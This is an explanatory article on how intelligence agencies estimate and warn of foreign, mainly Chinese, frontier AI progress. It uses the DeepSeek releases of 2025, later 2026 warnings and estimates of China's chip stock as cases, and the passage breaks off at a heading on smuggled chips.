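# Estimating and warning of foreign progress in frontier AI

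## What is being estimated, and who does the estimating

Estimating foreign progress in frontier AI means judging how capable another country's most advanced AI systems are, how fast they are improving and what they will be able to do next. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Governments care because a model that writes good software can also find ways to break into it, and because a rival with a large lead might turn it into military or economic power before anyone could respond. Most of the public evidence concerns American efforts to judge China. Most government work on the subject is secret, and outsiders see it mainly through threat assessments, congressional reports, occasional public warnings and official tests of models that anyone can obtain.

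Published judgements tend to be general. In their annual threat assessment, released in March 2026, American intelligence agencies called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and concluded that Beijing aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030, The Cipher Brief reported. According to Defense One (2026), the agencies said that a large talent pool, extensive datasets, government money and growing foreign partnerships drive Chinese adoption of AI. An official deciding whether to tighten controls on chip exports would need more exact estimates, such as how many months China trails and whether the gap is shrinking.

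### Estimates and warnings

An intelligence estimate is a reasoned judgement, with stated uncertainty, about something a rival hides or has not yet decided. An example would be "A Chinese company will probably match today's best American model within a year." A strategic warning alerts leaders to a major change in a rival's capability or intention early enough for them to act.

Unlike an estimate, a warning is no good if nobody reads it. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, reviewed decades of American definitions and found three recurring requirements: a warning must be communicated, arrive in time, and persuade. Cynthia Grabo, an early scholar of the subject whom Proctor quotes, held that no warning exists until the policymaker has received it and knows that he has. John Bird, once the senior American intelligence officer for warning, said that "warning that comes too late is not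 warning, it is entertainment." Warning too early also fails, because leaders who have heard several false alarms stop listening.

In the Cold War, strategic warning meant notice while an enemy was still preparing a nuclear attack. Later writers put figures on it, such as six months to two years, compared with days or weeks for tactical warning. AI fits this scheme awkwardly because a new model has no moment of launch for radar to detect. A warning about AI is early enough if the lead time, the interval between the first usable warning and the new capability having its effect, is at least as long as the response takes. Three months might be enough to change an export rule, but it would be little use to a government that needs two years to secure its power grid.

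In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, publicly warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close: "The timeline is not years, it is months." According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which draws on conversations with officials, the warning was urgent partly because Chinese and Japanese models had improved quickly and narrowed the gap sooner than the agencies expected. If that account is right, the agencies had underestimated the speed of foreign progress, and the warning was partly a correction.

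Skill at estimating does not guarantee skill at warning. In *The Limits of Prediction*, an essay in the CIA's own journal, the analyst Bobby W. (2019) argued that intelligence forecasts do well when they extend a trend and badly when the trend breaks, and that no technique can predict when the break will come. The essay cites a panel that the CIA's director set up in 1983 to review judgements made before great surprises. The panel traced the worst judgements to forecasts of a single outcome and a "prejudice toward continuity". An agency could be right about Chinese AI for years by predicting that the gap will stay roughly the same, and then be wrong in the year it changes, when the forecast matters most. A single document may attempt both jobs. *Back to the Future*, another CIA publication, treats the usual categories of analysis as overlapping, so an estimate may well contain a warning.

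### Secrets and mysteries

Analysts also have to distinguish secrets from mysteries. A secret is a fact that somebody knows, such as the number of chips in a company's largest cluster or last week's test scores for an unreleased model. A mystery is something nobody knows yet, because the outcome depends on things that haven't happened. Analysts can only work out which factors will decide it. Gregory Treverton, who managed the production of America's formal intelligence estimates as vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, made the same distinction in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, but called secrets "puzzles". The number of Soviet missiles was one such puzzle, and the United States spent billions on satellites and other systems to find the answer.

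AI research constantly produces mysteries, meaning questions that nobody can answer yet. A training method that improves a small model may do nothing for one a hundred times larger, and the developer finds out by paying for the large run. Until then, the result doesn't exist, so a spy can't steal it. Government decisions can be just as unsettled. Bobby W. recalls a senior analyst saying that even a seat in a foreign cabinet meeting would not reveal what that country would end up doing.

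Confusing the two can lead to serious mistakes. In Treverton's example, American intelligence treated Saddam Hussein's weapons as a puzzle about hardware and got it wrong. Analysts who had started from his state of mind might have asked whether he was boasting of weapons he didn't have in order to frighten his neighbours. AI companies also have reasons to exaggerate, since they want to impress investors and customers.

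Treverton thought puzzles were fairly stable, so that a piece missing today would usually keep its value tomorrow. This applies less well to AI than to missile silos, which took years to build, because a count of AI chips can be badly out of date within months. Still, learning a secret often narrows a mystery. If an agency discovers that a company has reserved its largest cluster for a single training run starting in March, it cannot know how good the model will be, but it can estimate roughly when somebody will find out.

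### What goes into a model, and what it leaves behind

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights. Software feeds the model enormous quantities of text, compares its guess at each next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later stages reward good solutions to problems. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less computing per answer, but the total grows with the number of users and with how long the model reasons before it answers. The same chips can often do both jobs, so an observer cannot tell from a busy data centre alone whether its owner is training a new model or serving customers.

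Progress draws on compute, data, methods and people. Compute, the processing power for training and running models, leaves by far the most physical evidence, including chip factories, shipments, large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House noted that the United States and its close allies hold near-monopolies on many components and processes needed to make advanced chips. Their companies therefore have sales records that can help estimate what a rival could build.

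Analysts can follow people through their publications, job changes and travel. Data is harder to follow because a training set fits on ordinary disks and crosses borders unseen, though a developer that buys data leaves contracts and invoices with the seller. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models released in November, found that some of these sellers were American firms. Methods leave almost no trace, since a better way of training may amount to a few pages of code or to what one engineer remembers. The first outward sign of it may be a model that scores higher than its developer's chips would suggest. Chip counts can therefore mislead when there is algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that yields more capability from the same compute. Many people concluded this after the Chinese company DeepSeek's releases in 2025. CNAS (2026), a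 Washington think tank, has urged the government to track both the inputs to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary) and the performance of frontier systems. Tracking performance would reveal gains in method that the inputs do not show.

Some developers publish their models' trained weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models, run them on their own machines and test them for as long as they like without the developer knowing. For an estimator, this is close to having a rival's equipment in the lab. Testers of a closed model can only send questions to the developer's service, and the developer can refuse them or change the model at any time. Even with the full weights, an estimator can learn little about how the developer produced them, including how much compute the work took, how many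 attempts failed, and how much of the model's ability came from somebody else.

The last of these has become a dispute in its own right because of distillation, in which a developer puts large numbers of questions to another, usually stronger, model, stores the answers (and any visible reasoning), and trains its own model to reproduce them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported a September warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA that companies based in China were distilling American frontier models. The House committee went further and concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way.

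Even if the committee is right that Chinese developers distilled American models, the estimate of their present capability should not fall, because a distilled model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can find it wherever the skill came from. But the forecast should change, because a developer that relies heavily on American outputs may slow down if it loses access to them, and may struggle to surpass the models it learned from. How heavily each Chinese company relies on them is knowable but secret. The committee was also arguing for penalties on extraction, and outsiders can weigh only part of its case because its report has a classified annex.

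### Four answers to "how far along is the rival?"

People who ask how far along China is may want to know about its best released model, its best unreleased model, its resources for building the next one, or its intentions. The evidence for each is different, and so is the confidence an analyst can justify.

Testing a country's best released model is the closest this field comes to measurement. Testers give the model the same problems as an American one and estimate the capability gap, which is how far the best models known from one country trail those from another. They usually express the gap in months. The result can be wrong, for instance if the developer trained the model on the test questions. Even a perfect result would only set a minimum for the country's capability, since it may have a better model than it has shown.

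Companies usually test a finished model before selling it, so a new model often stays secret for a short time. A state programme might never release its model. Delayed release also distorts comparisons. If American companies kept new models in-house for six months and Chinese companies for one, a comparison of released models would understate the American lead by about five months.

Resources for the next model include chips, electricity, money and staff. These too are secrets, but some are large and physical enough for satellites and trade records to reveal. How much capability they will produce is a mystery, even to an analyst who knows the exact size of a cluster, because it also depends on the owner's methods.

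Informed outsiders disagree about China's intentions, though less than it first appears. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for AGI. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that China almost certainly sees leadership in the race to AGI as critical to its national security. A government can think AGI would matter enormously and still spend its money on using AI in factories and hospitals, and a Chinese company can pursue AGI whatever officials prefer. For warning purposes, the narrower question is whether Beijing would begin a crash programme, a state-directed, high-priority effort to reach AGI quickly and probably in secret. If Chan is right, that is unlikely for now, but China's leaders could change their minds, and they may not themselves know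 what would make them do so.

### Who collects, and how

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* lists six kinds of collection, which reduce to about four for AI. Human intelligence comes from people. It includes espionage, but most of the collectors work openly, as military attachés or as officers who interview willing travellers. A well-placed engineer could describe an unreleased model or repeat what managers are planning, neither of which a satellite can photograph. Signals intelligence comes from communications intercepted by the National Security Agency. The list has no separate heading for breaking into a company's network to copy its files, and it makes sense to consider this alongside signals intelligence.

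The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency manages imagery, which covers pictures from cameras, radar and other sensors. Analysts combine it with maps to follow a site over time. The Defense Intelligence Agency manages a related specialty, measuring physical signatures, which might include the heat coming off a building. Open-source intelligence draws on public material, which is plentiful in AI and includes research papers, job advertisements, company filings and open-weight models. The official guide *How the IC Works* calls all of this raw intelligence until someone has examined and evaluated it. An intercepted boast about a new model, for example, is raw intelligence.

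The American intelligence community has eighteen members. The Director of National Intelligence leads it and is the president's principal adviser on intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the director shares the work of coordination with an under secretary at the Pentagon. The Energy Department is a less obvious member, with its own intelligence office. Its national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, so it employs people who can judge what a foreign cluster can be used for.

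The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests American and foreign models, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced AI for the British government. Both are outside the spy agencies, and they are strongest at assessing the best released model, because they can examine it directly and publish their findings. China has equal reason to follow the progress of American laboratories. Recorded Future expected China to keep using economic espionage and the recruitment of foreign talent to advance its own AI development, and it would also learn through them how far the Americans have got.

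### The Action Plan's instruction

The 2025 AI Action Plan explicitly told the government to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that could affect national security. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, attributes the plan to White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, then special adviser for AI David Sacks, and secretary of state Marco Rubio. The intelligence community, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office were to collaborate on the work.

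"Distribute" may be the most useful of the three verbs, because CAISI's testers understand models but do not run spies, and an intelligence officer with a stolen technical document may need a tester to say whether it matters. The item is a single sentence at the end of a list of measures to speed up AI adoption, after regulatory sandboxes and productivity studies. Many items in the plan begin by naming a lead agency, but this one names none and sets no deadline.

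Elsewhere in the plan, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio assigned related work to particular bodies. CAISI was to evaluate the capabilities of American and adversary systems and the state of international competition. The Commerce Department was to work with intelligence officials to find smuggled chips. Agencies including CAISI, the Energy Department and the intelligence community were to prioritise hiring leading AI researchers. CSET cautioned that the plan's main measures were only proposals, limited to tools the federal government already has. President Trump signed three accompanying executive orders on data-centre permits, technology exports and ideological bias in AI, but none on foreign intelligence. It is hard to tell from outside how far the agencies have carried out the instruction.

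The plan also uses the working assumption that, because the United States leads, the dangers found in American frontier models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. Forecasters can then take the capabilities of the best American model and add the lag to estimate when a rival will have them. This method takes little effort and is often sensible, but it depends on the rival being behind and taking the same approach. A Chinese laboratory that found a different method, or moved ahead, would have capabilities that no American model had previewed.

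## Why DeepSeek's 2025 releases came as a surprise

In January 2025, DeepSeek's models were roughly as good as those American laboratories had released some months earlier. DeepSeek had not overtaken the Americans, but news of its models still took about $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in a day. This is the main public case of surprise at foreign progress in frontier AI. Outsiders can study it closely because DeepSeek and its parent company had publicly described their chips, methods and ambitions for more than a year beforehand.

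### From hedge fund to frontier model

Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using machine learning, in 2015. Its stock of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) grew from 100 that year to 1,000 in 2019, according to Liang, who is quoted in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. High-Flyer invested in 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021 and had spent about $180 million on two data centres by mid-2022. Only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, had that many A100s.

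In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling China the A100 or the newer H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as the originals but passed data between chips more slowly. It could legally sell these chips to China until October 2023. High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek in May 2023, while those sales were still legal, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), an analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis.

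A year later DeepSeek released V2, a model so cheap to run that it started a price war. DeepSeek charged one yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices. In a July 2024 interview, available in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said he had not expected the price war.

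DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, it released R1, a reasoning model that was built on V3 and works through a problem step by step before answering. Both models were open-weight. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia's shares fell in what Fortune (2025) called the worst single-day rout ever recorded.

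White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt told reporters that the National Security Council was "looking into" DeepSeek's security implications and that Trump saw DeepSeek as a "wake-up call" for American industry (Axios, *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI*, 2025). Meyer wrote that the administration looked as unprepared as the investors (*Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, 2025).

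New technical information probably did not drive this reaction, because the market would then have fallen sooner. DeepSeek had published V3, along with the very low training cost that caused most of the alarm, about a month before the fall, and had released R1 a week before it. The main change in the last few days was that ordinary people had installed the app.

### What anyone could have read

Liang explained what he was doing from the start. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, a May 2023 interview with the Chinese business outlet 暗涌Waves, he said that High-Flyer had created DeepSeek because its large models had no direct connection with finance. Other Chinese profiles from that year covered the company's pursuit of AGI and even the floor area of its new office, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

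Specialists abroad took notice of DeepSeek after it released its V2 model. DeepSeek's engineers had redesigned attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it, so that it needed only 5% to 13% of the usual memory. SemiAnalysis's chief analyst thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, predicted that Chinese models would be as much of a force as Chinese drones and electric cars.

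*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), which DeepSeek published that August, described the company's 10,000-chip cluster down to the number of network switches. Each machine delivered about 83% of the performance of Nvidia's standard A100 system for 60% of the price. Readers could have learned, four months before V3 was released, that DeepSeek's engineers got unusual value out of their hardware.

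ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published its translation of the Liang interview on 27 November 2024, and its introduction called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". The interview contained information that would have been valuable even from a secret source. Liang estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, and said that DeepSeek was trying to close that gap. He also said that the problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips.

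These judgements are stronger evidence than the many from February 2025, because the people who made them did not yet know the outcome. They still don't prove that the event was easy to foresee. Other Chinese start-ups had admirers too, and a fair test would count how many of the companies that specialists recommended in 2024 went on to do nothing remarkable, which nobody seems to have done.

### The $5.6 million claim

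The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the training cost that alarmed investors by multiplying total GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage of training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
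| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, so pre-training would have taken about 54 days.

Outsiders can check whether the 2.8 million GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 is plausible, because the computing a model needs depends mostly on its size and the amount of text it learns from. The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model like V3. The close match is reassuring but not conclusive, because the amount of training text is DeepSeek's own figure, although anyone who downloads V3 can confirm its size. DeepSeek's claim to have used H800s, which exchange data slowly, has some independent support. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's point that many of V3's design choices make most sense for engineers working with that limitation.

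However, developing V3 cost far more than $5.6 million. DeepSeek's report excluded from that figure earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers remove or change one component to see what it contributes. The figure is based on the rental price of chips, so it leaves out salaries and the cost of acquiring data. It also excludes the cost of training the R1-series model that DeepSeek distilled to teach V3 some of its reasoning. DeepSeek later published a cost for R1 in the journal *Nature*, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. R1 was built on V3, so that cost is in addition to V3's.

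CSIS concluded that DeepSeek had not deceived anyone, because it said plainly what it was counting. Readers mistakenly compared the cost of one successful training run with American companies' total spending. A fairer comparison would be with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of similar ability, which Patel and colleagues say cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

Eleven days after R1 came out, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. About 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s. CSIS, summarising SemiAnalysis's figures, gives the remaining 30,000 as H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China. If the total is right, V3's training run used about 4% of these chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million.

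The estimate is less certain than it looks. It relies on anonymous industry sources, according to CSIS, and some of the H20s may have been ordered but not delivered. DeepSeek also shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some for trading. Patel and colleagues were confident only that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on GPUs, less than a third of the headline sum. The 10,000 H100s are the most sensitive part of the estimate, because Nvidia could never legally sell that chip to China and DeepSeek would have good reason to hide any it had.

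Still, this estimate was partly public before the shock. ChinaTalk's November introduction gave SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel's "best guess" that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper GPUs. A reader who knew that would have been less surprised by V3 in December, and less inclined to conclude that good AI no longer needs many chips.

### Where the warning failed

A warning can fail because nobody gathers the evidence, analysts misread it, their conclusion never reaches decision-makers, or decision-makers ignore it. Each failure has a different remedy, so it matters which one occurred.

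Poor collection seems the weakest explanation for missing the models themselves, given how much DeepSeek had published. The company was also fairly easy to pick out, even in an industry as large as China's. The Chinese interviewer who spoke to Liang in 2024 counted seven start-ups building large models, and High-Flyer was one of only five Chinese companies with 10,000 A100s in 2022. Either list would have led an analyst to DeepSeek. Better collection could have helped more with its unreleased work and its real stock of chips, which the company was not advertising.

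Analysts could also go wrong by assuming that Chinese developers lacked good hardware, which the US government itself had reason to doubt by 2024. CSIS reports that the officials who wrote the 2022 export controls expected Chinese buyers to be left with the V100, a chip from 2017. They had not realised that Nvidia could bring finished A100s under the limit by blowing tiny fuses on them. Former officials told CSIS that the mistake was clear inside the government by December 2022, but the rule changed only ten months later. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the year the original rule was in force, though not all of that was for AI chips.

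Assumptions about Chinese companies probably contributed to the surprise too. CSIS judged that someone was bound to reach DeepSeek's level of performance and cost around that time, and that the surprise was that a Chinese laboratory had done it, with a team educated almost entirely in China. Six months earlier, Liang had similarly said that V2 surprised Silicon Valley because a Chinese company had joined as an innovator, when most Chinese companies were used to following. Forecasters who extend trends can therefore predict the technology correctly and still be wrong about who will build it.

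It is harder to judge whether policymakers were warned. According to The Cipher Brief, some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, yet senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The article infers that the intelligence agencies had done only initial research and had not issued a warning. That may be so, but leaders who had ignored a warning might also profess surprise.

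In testimony to a House science subcommittee in April, Fist (2025, *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*) blamed the surprise on a lack of technical expertise inside government. Fist, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a research organisation, said that Washington's initial reaction relied only on DeepSeek's account of its own models because the government had no independent analysis. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models later. The testimony also cites an earlier surprise, Huawei's 2023 release of a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip.

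In the last week of January, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still asking whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says", according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). By then anyone could have downloaded V3 and tested it. Warner had access to classified briefings, so his question suggests, but doesn't prove, that nobody had given him a clear answer.

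The timing made it hard for the government to pay attention. V3 arrived in the last weeks of one administration and R1 on the first day of the next, when a new team was still taking over. But investors with billions of dollars at stake also had the month between the releases to read the V3 report, and most of them evidently did not think it important.

The public evidence points more clearly to failures of analysis and attention than to a failure of collection, but classified records could change that judgement. Outsiders do not know whether the agencies had written about DeepSeek before January 2025, what they said, or who read it. If officials received a good warning but overlooked it, hiring more technical analysts would not have prevented the surprise.

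### The case that nobody missed much

Fist also made the best argument that the surprise was overblown. He told the subcommittee that DeepSeek's most impressive work was comparable to American models from mid-2024, about eight months behind the state of the art. He thought the popular comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, was misleading because Sputnik was a dramatic leap in capability, whereas DeepSeek relied on American chips and research.

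Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument and told ChinaTalk that people were "way overreacting". He runs a competitor and wants tighter export controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement, but Patel and colleagues also saw V3 as part of a familiar pattern. They noted that a month before R1, Google had released a cheaper reasoning model that scored better on the few tests Google reported.

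Whether DeepSeek's costs were on trend depends on exactly how much Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train, which nobody outside Anthropic knows. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of four each year, and Amodei's view that the factor could be ten. Over eight months, those rates imply a saving of about 2.5 to 4.6 times. Fist puts V3's cost at about a tenth of that of equivalent American models from eight months earlier, which would be well ahead of the trend. But if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $20 million, which still counts as "tens of millions", V3 was less than four times cheaper, which is within the expected range and should not have been a surprise. These calculations are rough because they treat money and compute as interchangeable.

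Fist's eight-month estimate applies to one comparison, between V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and counts from the reported end of the American model's training. David Sacks of the White House compared R1 with OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier, and told Fox News in *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* that the American lead was between three and six months. Patel and colleagues attribute the quicker catch-up to the newness of reasoning models, for which modest amounts of compute still produced large gains. The four-month figure is more worrying for warning purposes because the gap was smallest in the newest technique. A forecaster who applied the general lag to reasoning models would have expected R1 too late.

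The sceptics are largely right that DeepSeek had not leapt ahead in capability, and an agency that only had to estimate how good China's best model was could have been off by a few months without much harm. But they are less convincing about warning. Even Amodei called it a milestone that a new competitor had joined the companies able to train frontier models. Fist argued that the models were behind, but said in the same testimony that their impact had caught Washington "off guard" even though the research was public and the reliance on American chips was known.

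Both of his points can be true, because leaders needed only a fairly modest warning. By November 2024 an analyst could reasonably have written that a little-known Chinese company would probably, within a few months, give away a model as good as the best American ones of the previous summer, and that people would take this as proof that export controls had failed. That would have given officials time to prepare a response. The fall in Nvidia's shares was more difficult to predict, and it is hard to blame an intelligence agency for missing it when investors did too.

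### What Congress and the CIA concluded

In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to the state-owned company China Mobile, and that the model censored its answers in line with Chinese law. The committee judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had distilled American models without permission. It also said that DeepSeek appeared to rely on Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that the United States now restricts.

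The committee relied heavily on American companies for its evidence on distillation. OpenAI told it that DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models, and had used those models to grade and filter training data. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and outsiders cannot inspect the evidence. According to TechSpot, DeepSeek's researchers later acknowledged in *Nature* that V3's training data contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's systems, but said they had been collected by accident with other text from the web.

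The committee cited SemiAnalysis for a total of "at least" 60,000 chips, which is the 50,000 Hoppers plus the 10,000 old A100s. SemiAnalysis had written that it *believed* DeepSeek had access to *around* 50,000 Hoppers. An estimate can easily lose its qualifiers like this before it reaches policymakers, and a reader of the committee's version would not know that the true number might be lower.

The committee also urged the government to "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise" in advanced AI, and called the existing approach piecemeal. It wanted agencies to monitor China's progress towards AGI by identifying the companies, researchers, data centres, energy projects and smuggling networks that mattered most. It also asked for contingency plans and for AI to feature in war games.

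This was sensible advice, but it doesn't fit well with the emphasis on theft in the rest of the findings. CSIS warned that it would be a great mistake to dismiss DeepSeek's achievements as a mixture of stolen property and propaganda, since American university researchers had already reproduced some of the results. An agency that attributed DeepSeek's success to theft would look for smuggled chips and fake accounts, and might well overlook the next paper like V2's, which was the best early sign in this case.

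In a July interview with The Washington Times (2025), the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, came close to admitting a failure of collection. In the newspaper's paraphrase, he said the intelligence community had historically not monitored technological and economic targets effectively enough. He did not tie this to DeepSeek in particular. He added that Trump and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, wanted a cultural shift. If his description is accurate, the weakness began with decisions about which foreign organisations to watch, before any analysis was written.

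### Surprised again in 2026

In June 2026, about a year after the committee's recommendation and the Action Plan's instruction, unexpectedly fast Chinese and Japanese progress, reported by Axios, helped prompt the Five Eyes warning. The leading Chinese example was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (also called Zhipu). In one public ranking, it was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the running cost. By July, eighteen months after the "wake-up call", Chow (2026) had reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that Chinese advances had left American policy at a crossroads.

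Limited evidence suggests that the same failure happened again. The Axios account relies on unnamed officials and doesn't say what the agencies had expected, so they could have been wrong by a month or by a year. The two errors also differed somewhat. In January 2025 people were surprised that a Chinese company was in contention at all. By 2026 nobody doubted that, and the mistake was about how fast Chinese companies were progressing.

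The Japanese example would have been hard to detect by watching for large training runs, and counting Japan's chips would have given no warning. Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra is an orchestrator, a system that passes work among publicly available models. The company claims that Fugu Ultra can match Anthropic's Mythos, then the most feared model for hacking. If the claim is right, a country can come close to the frontier without training a frontier model of its own.

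In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee wrote that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in critical areas, above all cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back as too dangerous five months before. That gap was close to the six months previously assumed, but a model five months behind could now do more harm, especially if anybody could download it and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

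The chairmen had received classified briefings, and in their public account they blame past failures on responding far too late to early warnings. A House committee warned about Huawei's network equipment in 2012, for example, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

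## Counting a rival's chips and computing power

The dispute over DeepSeek's hardware concerned one company, but judging what a whole country could train or run requires counting chips that many buyers obtained by several routes, some illegal. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, is a detailed public attempt to do this for China as of roughly the end of 2025. It adds together the chips that China bought legally, that smugglers brought in, that Chinese companies made, and that Chinese customers use remotely in other countries.

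| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Its low and high ends match the sums of the four estimates' low and high ends, as if all four estimates would miss in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, a rough calculation would narrow the range to about 2.2 to 4 million.

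Legal imports are the most reliable part of the estimate, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their sales. But future imports are still hard to forecast. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than any it could sell there before. Chinese customs then blocked the imports, and by April 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing from them, according to AI Central.

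### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Analysts convert each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. They usually measure speed in operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format good enough for much AI work. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion of these a second, according to Epoch AI, a research group whose chip data ChinaTalk used for much of its count. Huawei's Ascend 910C does not support the same 8-bit format, so Epoch compares the two chips on 16-bit numbers, where the H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second.

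| Chip | Number in ChinaTalk's count | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 499,000 |

Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5, so one smuggled B200 adds as much to the total as 17 legal H20s.

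Peak speed leaves out memory, networking and software. When a model writes an answer, the chip reads the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast it can respond. The H20 has fast memory but slow arithmetic. Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than the H100 at serving users, yet it counts for less than a sixth as much in H100e. H20s make up almost half of China's legal imports measured in H100e, so the unit probably understates how many users those imports could serve. It also counts an H800 as a full H100 despite the H800's slower links, which matter when thousands of chips train one model together.

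For Huawei, by contrast, the estimate is probably too high. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that DeepSeek's researchers found a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. At that rate, the 650,000 910Cs would equal 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000. Poor software is one reason for the weaker performance. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and badly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still could not complete a run.

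Estimates vary with the unit used. Epoch forecasts that if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its 2028 output would be about 1% of Nvidia's measured by arithmetic, but 3.2% measured by memory bandwidth. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for 8-bit compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Analysts still use H100e because manufacturers publish peak speeds and the older estimates are all in that unit.

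### Smuggled chips

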